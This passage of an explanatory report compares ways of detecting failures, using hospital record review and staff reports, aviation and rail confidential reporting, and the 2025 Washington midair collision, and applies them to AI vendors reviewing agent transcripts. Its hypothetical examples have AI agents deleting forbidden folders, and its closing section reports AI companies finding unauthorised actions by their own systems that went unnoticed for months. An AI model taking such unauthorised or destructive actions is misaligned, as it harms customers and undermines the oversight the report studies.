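In a longer test, reported in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy became more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But answering for their reasoning, known as process accountability, led people to share more useful knowledge with others, and combining the two kinds kept some of each advantage.

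Unlike forecasters, though, incident reviewers often don't learn whether they were right. If a reviewer decides that an agent's deletion was a harmless slip, nothing may ever confirm or refute her judgment. A vendor could give her a form of outcome accountability by mixing transcripts with known faults into her work and scoring her on how many she finds, whether or not those faults had hurt anyone.

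### Hiding the outcome from reviewers

The simplest remedy for outcome bias is to withhold the result from the reviewer. For the deleted folder, someone else would cut the transcript just after the agent issued the deletion command. The reviewer would judge the permission, the instruction and the agent's action, and write down her answers. She would learn that the backup had worked only after that, so that she could assess the recovery too.

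The experiments support this idea only indirectly. Aiyer and colleagues note that neither their study nor the original included a group that was not told the result. It is therefore unclear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. If ratings made without knowing the result are close to those made after a success, hiding the outcomes of near misses would barely change how strictly reviewers judge them.

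Hiding the result can also be difficult. A transcript may reveal it through the agent's apology or an angry message from a customer, and a reviewer whose queue contains only complaints can guess that something went wrong. Mixing harmful and harmless cases in one queue would make that guess less reliable. When records are poor, the result may be one of the few clues to what happened, and Baron and Hershey accept it as evidence in that situation.

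More specific questions may reduce outcome bias when reviewers already know the result. Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* advises hospitals to give reviewers case-specific questions about the process of care. This is professional advice, not an experimental finding, but some evidence supports the general approach. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others (2016) in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias.

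The near-miss studies raise a separate problem for companies that collect harmless events. A monthly report that reads "50 forbidden deletions, all restored" looks like a record of 50 successes. Managers might then loosen the agent's permissions, in which case the reporting scheme would have increased the risk. The company could instead list what each customer would have lost and explain that a single backup prevented every loss. Even a well-worded warning needs someone with the authority to act on it, and aviation's reporting programmes have not always had such a person.

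### What the experiments leave untested

Most of these experiments gave individuals a short written case and asked for a rating or a choice, whereas review teams discuss cases, request more records and can change their minds. According to Dillon, it is an open question which view prevails when some members of a group see a near miss as a sign of resilience and others see it as a sign of vulnerability. Experience may also matter, as Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found less outcome bias among senior medical staff.

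The experiments also measured reviewers' verdicts, not how many faults they found. An anaesthetist who called the care appropriate might still have noticed every error in it. Outcome bias could lower a review's capture rate if people stop looking for faults once they know that the case ended well, but none of these studies tested that.

No published experiment of this kind appears to have used reviewers of AI transcripts. Participants in the existing studies judged other people, and a reviewer may be more or less forgiving of software. A vendor could test whether the outcome affects these reviewers' judgments by adapting the method of Caplan and colleagues. It would prepare three versions of each transcript with known faults: one in which a backup restores the files, one in which the customer loses them, and one that stops before the result. It would give each version to different reviewers,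 then compare their ratings and the number of faults they found.

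## Hospital studies that compared detection methods on the same patients

Hospital researchers have measured how many faults each method finds, which the experiments on outcome bias did not. They search for errors or injuries in the same group of patients using two or more methods, then compare the lists. These studies come closest to directly testing whether one method finds more than another.

A hospital whose staff file 500 incident reports a year may be more dangerous than one whose staff file 100, or its staff may just be more willing to report. When several detection methods cover the same patients, the true number of errors is the same for all of them, so a difference in the counts must come from the methods or from what each one counts as an error. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015), in *What are incident reports telling us?*, compared incident reports at two Australian hospitals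 with the medication errors they found through audit and observation. According to a Macquarie University press release, the number of incidents that staff reported had no relationship to the actual error rate.

Most of these studies compare voluntary staff reports with active review, in which someone searches the patients' records or watches the work whether or not anyone has raised a concern. They therefore provide a lot of evidence about who should look for problems, less about whether to start from harm or from behaviour, and very little about confidentiality.

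### Case notes and staff reports in an English hospital

*Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, by Baba-Akbari Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, covers 1,006 admissions to a large National Health Service hospital in early 2004. The researchers looked for unintended events in patients' care that led to harm or could have, so their count includes near misses.

Five trained nurses screened the case notes against 18 criteria, such as an adverse drug reaction or an unplanned return to the operating theatre. If the notes met any criterion, a doctor read them and judged whether an incident had occurred. Medical staff also read a sample of the notes that met none, in case the screening had missed any incidents. The researchers then looked up the same admissions in the hospital's reporting system.

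The case-note review and the staff reports together identified 324 incidents: 270 were only in the case notes, 21 were only in the staff reports, and 33 were in both. The case-note review therefore found 94% of the known incidents, and staff reported 17%.

Part of that gap comes from how incidents were defined. The total includes 85 unplanned readmissions and 44 infections, which not every hospital expects its staff to enter in an incident reporting system. For the 139 incidents that the researchers thought staff should always report, the reviewers still found 85%, while staff reported 39%.

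The researchers judged that 136 of the 324 incidents had harmed the patient. The reviewers found all 136, but staff had reported only six. Staff had reported 48 of the 188 harmless incidents, or about a quarter. Staff in this hospital were more likely to report harmless incidents than harmful ones, the reverse of what the simple model of reporting predicts.

Falls probably explain much of this, since they made up 29 of the 54 reports. A fall is sudden, easy to recognise and often leaves the patient unhurt, whereas an infection develops over days and a nurse may treat it without thinking of it as an incident. The model depends on someone recognising that something reportable has happened, and for many of the harmful incidents no one may have done so.

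The study covered only one hospital, but that hospital was among the high reporters to the national system, so its staff were not unusually reluctant to report incidents. When a second doctor independently read 90 of the records, the two doctors disagreed in nine cases about whether an incident had occurred.

### The Global Trigger Tool

Reading whole records takes a lot of time, so in 2003 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American organisation that works on patient safety, developed a faster method called the Global Trigger Tool. A trigger is a clue in the record that something may have gone wrong, such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a medicine, or a dose of an antidote. Two or three trained employees, usually nurses and pharmacists, look for triggers in the records of discharged patients. When they find one, they read the related parts of the record more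 closely, because a trigger doesn't prove that the patient was harmed. After finding a dose of an antidote, for example, they might find an overdose the day before. If they conclude that medical care injured the patient, they rate the injury's severity, and a physician checks their work.

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared the tool with two other detection methods on 795 patients from three large American hospitals. The other methods were each hospital's voluntary reports and the Patient Safety Indicators, an automated search of the diagnosis codes that hospitals record at discharge. Of the 393 injuries they counted, the researchers credited 354 to the trigger tool, 35 to the automated search and four to voluntary reports. They had picked these hospitals for their well-established safety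 programmes, so neglect of safety probably doesn't explain why there were so few voluntary reports.

The three counts add up to exactly 393, so either no injury was on more than one list, which is hard to believe, or the researchers credited each injury to a single method. They credited four deaths, the most severe category of injury, to the trigger tool and four to the automated search. If no death was on both lists, the trigger tool missed half of the deaths.

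Every author also had ties to the institute that developed the trigger tool, and the institute paid for part of the study. The researchers did check the tool against a more thorough review at one hospital, where a local team led by a physician read everything available about the same patients, including their earlier health history. Of the patients who had at least one injury, the trigger tool identified 94.9%, the Patient Safety Indicators 5.8%, and the voluntary reports none.

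They also tested a second automated search at that hospital, which used many more diagnosis codes. It identified 46.6% of the injured patients, eight times the share the Patient Safety Indicators found, but it wrongly flagged about 10% of the patients who had no injury. How much an automated search finds thus depends heavily on what its designers have it look for, and a wider search produces more false alarms for people to check.

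The trigger tool is a form of active review, but it isn't process-focused, because reviewers count only injuries. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose and the patient is unharmed, reviewers don't count the error.

### How much harm hospitals knew about

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services, started with injuries that physicians had already found in the records of a national sample of patients. The patients all had Medicare, the federal insurance that mainly covers people over 65, and had left hospital in October 2008. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether their own reporting systems contained the same injuries.

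The systems contained 40 of the 293 injuries, or 14%. Staff had reported only two of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability. They had reported every fall, but only one of 17 injuries related to catheters. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the investigators asked for the documents roughly two years after the events and some hospitals may have been reluctant to release sensitive ones. In an interview with AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, Classen similarly estimated that voluntary systems miss 90% to 95% of adverse events.

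The inspector general repeated the study with patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, reports that hospitals missed about half of the injuries, compared with 86% in the earlier study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the new study also treated an injury as caught if the hospital had found it through another kind of surveillance. A companion memo, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), shows that hospitals had definitely recorded 94 of the 266 injuries they gave answers about, or 35%. The investigators couldn't tell whether hospitals had recorded another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

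Fierce Healthcare also reports that hospitals had flagged 54% of the 94 through reviews of medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, the monitoring included automated alerts, which can warn staff of sepsis, for example. Much of the improvement since 2008 may therefore have come from hospitals searching for injuries rather than from staff reporting more of them.

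Mandatory outcome-based reporting also missed most of the injuries it covered, according to the memo. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 injuries to an outside body, and they reported five. In one of the other cases, a patient died after waiting five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue, and the hospital's staff could not confirm that anyone had told the state. The 2008 results were worse. State rules covered 35 of the 293 injuries, but hospitals had reported only three to the states. The legal duty to report harm had little effect when hospitals did not recognise the harm or misunderstood the rules.

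### Watching the work

The National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) cites a large 2002 study by Flynn and others in which direct observation found more medication errors than chart review or incident reports did. An observer can see a nurse prepare the wrong dose even if she never notices the mistake and the patient feels no effect, while charts and incident reports contain only what somebody wrote down.

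In the Australian study, observers saw clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, in 27.4% of the drug administrations they watched. In 10.2% of administrations, they judged the error to be clinically important, meaning that it could have harmed the patient. Macquarie University says that staff reported none of these errors. This result is the most relevant here to harmless failures because the observers judged how the drug was given, not what happened to the patient afterwards. But a nurse can't report an error she doesn't know about, so the lack of reports is evidence that staff missed errors as well as that they didn't report errors they noticed.

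Asking staff directly can produce many more reports. *Medication Errors in a Swiss Cardiovascular Surgery Department* describes a trial in which nurses returned 987 special forms in one month and reported 288 medication errors, far more than the hospital's usual reporting system detected. The method required no record searches or observation of nurses, but the reported errors came to only 1.2% of the doses given. The Swiss and Australian figures come from different hospitals and may use different definitions, so they can't be compared precisely, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if nurses overlook many of their own errors.

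### Which comparisons include harmless errors

Several of the largest differences come from studies that counted only injuries. Those studies can't show whether active review finds more harmless errors.

| Study | What it counted | Found by active review | Found in staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues | Events that did or could have led to harm | 94% of 324 | 17% |
| Westbrook and colleagues | Medication errors, harmful or not | Errors in 27.4% of observed administrations | None of those errors |
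| Classen and colleagues | Injuries | 90% of 393 | 1% |
| HHS Office of Inspector General, 2008 patients | Injuries | All 293, the starting list | 14% |
| HHS Office of Inspector General, 2018 patients | Injuries | All 299, the starting list | No separate figure; staff reports and other surveillance together had 35% of the 266 with answers, and another 16% were unclear |

Only two studies in the table included harmless events, and together they covered one hospital in England and two in Australia. In all three hospitals, active review found many more events than staff had reported. The large study by Flynn and others, which counted medication errors rather than injuries, had a similar result.

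### Would confidentiality close the gap?

None of these studies tested how confidentiality affects reporting, and neither the English study nor the one by Classen and colleagues describes how confidential the staff reports were. A hospital could test this by promising confidentiality to the staff on some wards and not on others, then comparing both groups' reports with the patients' records.

The closest evidence on confidential reporting comes from non-punitive reporting. The National Academies found that hospitals had increased internal reporting by making it non-punitive, but that the resulting rates "still vastly underestimate the true incidence" of errors. This is only a rough guide, because non-punitive reporting isn't always confidential.

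The inspector general's 2012 figures give a rough upper limit on how much a promise of protection could increase reporting. Hospital administrators, explaining why injuries went unreported, thought staff had not seen 62% of all the injuries as reportable, often because there was no obvious error or the injury was a known side effect. Another 25% went unreported even though staff normally reported injuries of that kind. Reporting all of these would have raised the share in the reporting systems from 14% to 38%. Fear of blame can't explain the whole 25%, since the administrators suspected that staff lacked time or assumed a colleague would file the report. So even with perfect protection, record review would probably have found more than twice as many injuries as the reporting systems.

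This upper limit depends on administrators' guesses about what their staff were thinking. Some nurses may have recognised an injury but called it a side effect because that was convenient, and protection could then achieve more. But the usual reasons for not reporting, such as fear and workload, apply only once someone has recognised the event, and active review can find events that nobody recognised.

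Confidentiality can also make a reporting scheme harder to evaluate. A 2005 law protects reports that hospitals send to approved bodies called patient safety organisations. The HHS Office of Inspector General had to leave any such reports out of its 2025 memo, so it could not say how many of the 94 recorded injuries hospitals had reported to those organisations.

### What staff reports add

The reviewers in the English hospital missed 21 incidents that staff had reported. Four were falls, five involved drugs and the other 12 were miscellaneous. All 21 were minor, but minor incidents can still be useful to someone who wants to learn from near misses. If a nurse picks up the wrong vial, rereads the label and puts it back, she has no reason to mention it in the patient's notes, so even a reviewer with unlimited time wouldn't find it there. Her report could be the only evidence that two drugs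 on the same shelf look alike.

Staff can also explain why something happened. The inspector general's investigators interviewed administrators at the 34 hospitals where staff had reported at least one of the injuries. The administrators knew that the reports were incomplete but relied on them because the staff involved gave more detail about the circumstances and what had gone wrong. Someone who reads the record months later often can't get that detail. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a study of incident reports, complaints and legal claims, lists this as a disadvantage of record review, along with its cost and its lack of real-time information. Trigger-tool reviewers wait until the patient has left, whereas a nurse can file a report on the day of the event.

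Some administrators worried, however, that reports drew resources towards falls, which happen at a single moment, and away from slower problems such as blood clots. Reports are also of little use unless hospitals act on them. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported injuries and changed a policy after five. In the 2025 study, Fierce Healthcare reports, the inspector general had enough information to tell what followed 48 of the recorded injuries. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them and made improvements after 11.

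Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues suggest that hospitals routinely review a sample of case notes, partly to monitor how well their reporting systems work. Using both methods seems sensible, because a sample of notes is enough to estimate how often something goes wrong, and staff reports can supply the causes and near misses that the notes leave out.

### Estimating what every method missed

Two detection methods used together still miss some events. Researchers can estimate how many from the overlap between the events each method found. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

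Suppose reviewers find 60 medication errors in a ward's records, staff report 40, and 12 errors are on both lists. Together, the lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different errors. The reviewers found 12 of the 40 errors that staff reported, or 30%. If the reviewers also found 30% of all the errors on the ward, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200.

With a small overlap, this simple ratio tends to overestimate the total. Chapman's formula corrects for most of that:

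N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. The example gives (61 × 41 / 13) − 1, or about 191 errors, so neither method found about 103 of them. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 38, so the total could plausibly be anywhere between about 120 and 265.

The formula also works on the 139 incidents that the English researchers thought staff should always report. Reviewers found 118 of them, staff reported 54, and 33 were on both lists. The estimated total is (119 × 55 / 34) − 1, which by coincidence is also about 191. Based on that total, reviewers found 62% of the incidents rather than 85%, and staff reported 28% rather than 39%. The published percentages counted only incidents that at least one method had found, so they probably overstated both capture rates.

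The calculation assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. That is doubtful in a hospital. Reviewers found 25 of the 29 falls that staff had reported but only two of the seven drug problems. If both methods easily find conspicuous events and often miss the rest, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. In the invented example, an overlap of 24 instead of 12 would reduce the estimate from 191 to 99. A staff report can also increase the overlap if it prompts someone to describe the event in the patient's notes. The estimate doesn't count events that neither method could find, such as an unnoticed wrong dose that left no trace.

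Researchers can reduce the problem by making a separate estimate for each kind of event. In the English hospital, the two methods found 52 falls, and the formula estimates a total of about 56. They found 24 drug problems, and the formula estimates about 52. The estimate for drug problems depends on only two events that both methods found, so it suggests little more than that many drug problems may have been missed.

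Methods that specialise in different events cause the opposite error. The National Academies describe a 1998 study by Jha and others that found 617 injuries from medicines. Chart review identified 65% of them, an automated search of computer records 45%, and voluntary reports 4%, but only 12% were found by both chart review and the automated search. Using counts calculated from those percentages, the formula gives a total of roughly 1,500 injuries, which is probably too high because different methods seem to suit different types of medication error. If a computer is better at spotting abnormal test results and a human reader is better at noticing symptoms, their lists will overlap very little even when together they miss few injuries. Poor matching also inflates the estimate, because researchers count an injury twice if they don't recognise that it is on both lists.

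An AI vendor could use the formula to compare a transcript search with its customers' reports. But if its engineers had based the search on past complaints, it would mostly find the kinds of failure that customers already report, and the formula would underestimate the number of undetected failures.

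## Confidential reporting in aviation and rail

The hospital studies provide little evidence about confidentiality, but since 1976 American aviation has promised it to people who report problems, and railways in Britain and the United States later did the same. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, investigators could compare confidential reports with radar records of the same airspace.

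### How NASA's reporting system works

In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching to land near Washington. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same ridge about six weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened on 15 April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it and NASA runs it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that the FAA expected that its power to punish people would discourage them from using the programme.

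Anyone may file a report, but most reports come from people who work in aviation, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. The programme receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*.

An analyst can phone the person who filed a report to ask questions. NASA then removes the person's name and returns the strip of the form that carried it, stamped with the date. Federal rules bar the FAA from using the report to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

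The date stamp matters because the FAA may hear of the same event from someone else. It can then still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot filed within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been unintentional and not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. This immunity helps most when a pilot suspects that the FAA will find out anyway. It gives pilots much less reason to report mistakes that nobody else saw, so ASRS probably attracts fewer reports of them.

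The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US transport safety board's report on the Washington accident, describes how NASA handles the reports it receives. Specialists screen each one for hazards and alert the organisations concerned to anything critical. Analysts then merge reports of the same event, remove identifying details, and code the result for a public database. NASA also sends bulletins to the authorities and holds monthly calls with them, but it can't order an airline or the FAA to change anything.

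### Other ways to watch the same flights

Under an airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots report to a committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials. The airline can't use a report the committee has accepted to discipline anyone. The committee rejects reports that appear to involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. Air traffic controllers have their own version, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program. Unlike NASA, these committees can ask their own organisations to fix problems. However, the law protects accepted ASAP reports from public disclosure, so outsiders learn less from them.

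In flight-data monitoring, an airline downloads data from its aircraft's recorders and searches for signs of trouble, such as a collision warning, so it can find problems that nobody noticed. In a cockpit observation audit, a trained observer rides on ordinary flights and notes the crew's errors, including those the crew misses. These audits resemble the hospital studies in which observers watched nurses give drugs. However, they cover only a small share of flights, and crews know someone is watching.

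*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony to Congress by the safety board's chair, cites a 2020 commission on military aviation. The commission concluded that the armed services would gain "invaluable" data by making full use of pilots' reports, flight data and cockpit audits. The Army unit involved in the collision had no programme for monitoring flight data, and its pilots rarely filed reports.

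### Reports and radar over Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter flew into the path of a regional jet that was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport, and all 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter's crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear of it, an arrangement called visual separation. They were flying along Route 4, which follows the Potomac River. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, over the river's east bank, would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33.

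The safety board collected the earlier records of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. The yearly radar figures in the table are calculated from the totals.

| Record | Period | Close calls | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' confidential reports (ASAP) | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Controllers' confidential reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
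| NASA's public database (ASRS) | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | About 4,700 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | About 26 |

Pilots' confidential reports equaled about 0.4% of the 15,214 encounters in the wider radar count, but 68% of those in the narrower one. Many of the encounters in the wider count may have been routine, since the radar data don't show whether a helicopter crew had the other aircraft in sight. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so a researcher could make confidential reporting look good or bad by choosing what distance counts as close.

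Neither percentage is a true capture rate, because nobody could match individual reports to radar tracks. The safety board received only summaries of the pilots' reports, without identifying details. As with the protected hospital reports, confidentiality makes the scheme harder to evaluate.

In the Washington data, controllers filed about four times as many mandatory reports of close calls each year as confidential ones. This is the closest the data come to a test of confidentiality, because both kinds of report came from people doing the same job in the same airspace. The comparison isn't fair, since the periods differ and a controller who had already filed the required report had less reason to write another. It does show that mandatory reporting can capture harmless events if the requirement covers them.

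The final report makes clear that the figure of 15,214 came from radar, although FlightGlobal (2025) quoted Homendy in March 2025 as saying that the data came from "a voluntary safety reporting system". The figure is therefore evidence for automatic detection, not for voluntary reporting.

### What each record missed

Radar could show how common a hazard was. On the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened, 260 of 523 helicopter flights in a 13-month sample went above the height limit at least once. A few pilots had reported helicopters flying too high, but nobody could have told from those reports that about half the flights did.

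Pilots and controllers described what led to close calls, including missed warnings, garbled radio messages, and the strain on one controller who had to handle both helicopters and airliners. A pilot landing on runway 33 reported that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the airliner and then appeared to turn into its path. Radar data would have shown only another close pass, but the pilot's report showed that visual separation could fail on the approach to runway 33, where it later failed.

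Cockpit equipment missed events near the ground. Airliners carry a system that warns of nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, issues instructions to climb or descend. During a descent, it stops issuing those instructions below 900 feet to avoid false alarms. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, required its pilots to report the instructions but not the milder warnings. Around half the airliners using the airport didn't save the milder warnings in the data their airlines monitored. Reagan National would have ranked 114th of 257 airports by its rate of instructions to climb or descend, which was well below the national average.

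The Army's records contained no close calls near the airport. Military helicopters made 79% of the helicopter flights on the Washington routes near the airport in the 13-month sample, so the lack of recorded close calls is a sign of poor detection. The Army brigade's safety manager said its pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Some pilots may not have known about their close calls, because a helicopter without the collision-warning system gets no alert when it triggers one in an airliner.

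### Who held the data, and why nobody acted

Most of the records reached the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, an FAA-backed exchange with more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. The programme had identified some risk near two bridges, but before the accident it wasn't actively monitoring the radar data on close encounters. The Army didn't take part in the programme. The airline, PSA, took part but had no access to the radar data, and its own data took three to six months to appear in the shared system.

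Under a 2012 agreement, the safety board may ask the exchange only for information related to specific airline accidents, and the exchange's board must approve each request. The safety board therefore has to wait for an accident before it can request anything from the exchange's large collection of harmless events.

The controllers' union told investigators that its reviews of confidential reports from pilots and controllers had not identified a raised risk of collision at the airport either. The 85 relevant pilots' reports were among 16,116 connected with the airport, or about one in 190. Reviewers who read each report separately could easily have treated each close call as an isolated event.

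The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to nearly all the relevant information. One of its systems automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers classed none of them as a near mid-air collision. Homendy says the reviews were subjective and focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule. An aircraft under approved visual separation might pass very close to another without breaking one. The reviewers also didn't normally look up the voluntary reports, where they might have learned that a pilot had been frightened.

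Yet a group of controllers at the airport had seen the danger. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, they proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA had not adopted it. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but it refused, saying that "hotspots" were for movements on the ground. FAA rules required a yearly review of the chart, but the agency couldn't produce records of any reviews.

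Fear may have made matters worse. Controllers at the tower said they were comfortable using their confidential programme, but other staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. Some spoke to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. A confidential programme that protects people who file reports may not protect those who later have to argue for a change.

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision and removed that part of Route 4 from its charts within seven weeks. Controllers had been asking for this for more than a decade, so the decisive failure was in responding to a hazard that had already been detected. When one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had been setting off airliners' collision warnings, it changed its procedures. The safety board now wants the FAA to tell operators promptly about such events and to publish a database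 of close encounters.

### Why a rise in reports can be good news

The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a vendor's AI agents delete 200 forbidden folders in a month and staff report 5% of the deletions, or 10. The vendor then repairs a fault and promises not to punish anyone. The next month, the agents delete 100 forbidden folders and staff report 40% of the deletions, or 40. The vendor receives four times as many reports even though the number of deletions has halved.

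In 2001, a new Danish law let air traffic controllers report their own mistakes without punishment. Reports to Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year under the law. Nearly all of the increase must have come from more reporting, because flying in Denmark can't have become sixty times as dangerous in a year.

A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports from charter operators falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests that better safety and seasonal effects contributed, but accepts that fewer people may have been taking part. In its full-year review, it treats a drop in reports and events as encouraging and says it will check for "reporting fatigue". The year's 2,079 reports covered 1,458 events, so the number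 of reports also depends on how many people report each event.

As in the hospital studies, a second method of detection can help distinguish better detection from worsening safety. If reports double while radar shows the same number of close encounters, detection has probably improved. If both double, safety may be getting worse. An AI vendor could make a similar comparison by running the same search on a random sample of transcripts each month.

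### The close-call programme on American railways

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) applies the aviation model to American railways. Employees report to NASA, which removes their names. A peer review team from the unions, management and the Federal Railroad Administration then looks for root causes and recommends corrective actions. The railway is supposed to track the results and tell its staff about them.

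The Federal Railroad Administration tried the programme at four sites, run by Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. According to the agency, average reporting rates at the sites in the early years ranged from 0.60 to 2.96 reports a month per 100 eligible employees. As with hospitals, the site with the most reports was not necessarily the least safe.

Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, evaluated the trial over 12 years. They used company records, interviews, and surveys of safety culture, meaning how staff and managers treat safety in practice. Derailments fell at three sites, injuries at one and disciplinary hearings at two, while safety culture improved at all four sites. At one site, derailments caused by human factors fell by 41%. At another, derailments were 30% lower and injuries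 18% lower when staff used the programme heavily.

These results are promising, but Ranney and colleagues say only that the improvements came "in the presence of" the programme. Showing that the programme caused them would require a comparison with similar sites that didn't have it. Traffic, equipment, training and management can all change over 12 years, and a site that joins after an unusually bad period would probably improve anyway.

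A change in management could also explain the difference between periods of heavy and light use. A new manager who cares about safety might encourage staff to file reports and also enforce speed limits in the yard. Derailments would then fall while reports rose, even if nobody acted on the reports. The fall in disciplinary hearings is also weak evidence of safer work. The programme protects staff from discipline when they file reports, so hearings could have become rarer even if staff drove trains the same way as before.

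Chance is another problem when the counts are small. If derailments are independent and a site is equally busy in two periods of equal length, a fall by a fraction f is distinguishable from chance at the usual 95% level only if the first period had more than about

n = 3.84(2 − f) / f²

derailments. For a fall of 41%, n is about 36. Safety+Health's *'Close call' reporting system improves safety for railroads* describes an earlier study of one site, where derailments fell by about 15%. For a fall of that size, n is about 316, which is a lot of derailments for one site.

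A later evaluation, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), sorted the changes that railways made in response to reports. Administrative or organisational changes made up 43.5%, and another 27.2% were "symbolic", usually signs and other warnings. Only 15.5% were engineering changes. A new sign may help, but only if a tired driver reads it, so a high share of signs and rules is a reason to expect modest effects on accidents.

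Multer and colleagues also found that some reports lacked detail and took a long time to process, and that small railways had trouble keeping reporters' identities secret. They had access to a comparison of accidents at participating and non-participating railways, but their executive summary does not list a change in accidents among the outcomes. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because railways choose whether to join. Only 23 of nearly 800 had joined by August 2022, according to HSToday, and those 23 may have cared more about safety before they joined.

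The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) uses documents and information from safety managers and peer reviewers to examine how one of the largest freight railways set up a newer trial of confidential reporting. The evaluation was meant to improve the trial while it was running and did not set out to measure accidents, so it does not yet show whether confidential reporting reduces them.

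Britain has had a confidential channel, CIRAS, for longer. It began on Scottish railways in 1996 and became national after the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. Staff report a concern to an independent team, which removes identifying details, asks the company for a response and passes the answer back. This gives them the feedback that hospital staff said they lacked. They can also report a hazard, such as an exhausting shift pattern, before anything has gone wrong. But there appears to be no published study that compares accident rates with and without CIRAS, so the evidence is limited to the reports it receives and the changes companies make.

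### From more reports to fewer accidents

There is a fairly strong case that these programmes help find problems. People used them to report failures that had hurt no one and to explain causes that radar could not record. But the Washington records do not support relying on confidential reports alone, because automatic monitoring recorded many more encounters and the Army's voluntary system recorded none.

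It is much harder to show that the programmes prevent accidents. ASRS opened to the whole country at once, which left no comparable group of American pilots without it. Since then, airlines have adopted better collision warnings, training and flight-data monitoring, any of which could have reduced accidents. Serious airline accidents, like those at nuclear reactors, are also too rare for their number to show much about whether the programmes work. The Washington collision was the deadliest air accident in the United States since November 2001, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

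As in hospitals, someone has to act on the reports. If the FAA had moved Route 4 after the near collision of 2013, the 2025 collision would probably not have happened, and accident statistics would not have shown that the controllers who proposed the change had helped prevent it.

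## What AI companies found by reviewing their own transcripts

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each searched a very large number of transcripts of their own AI systems and found unauthorised actions that nobody had noticed for months. The transcripts are a similar record to the radar data from Washington, which showed thousands of close encounters that no pilot or controller had reported. Most of the transcripts came from tests and training, not from customers. The searches show what a company can find by reviewing its records, as hospitals do, but they are hardly any evidence about confidentiality because they did not depend on anyone coming forward in confidence.

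### A search prompted by a competitor's accident

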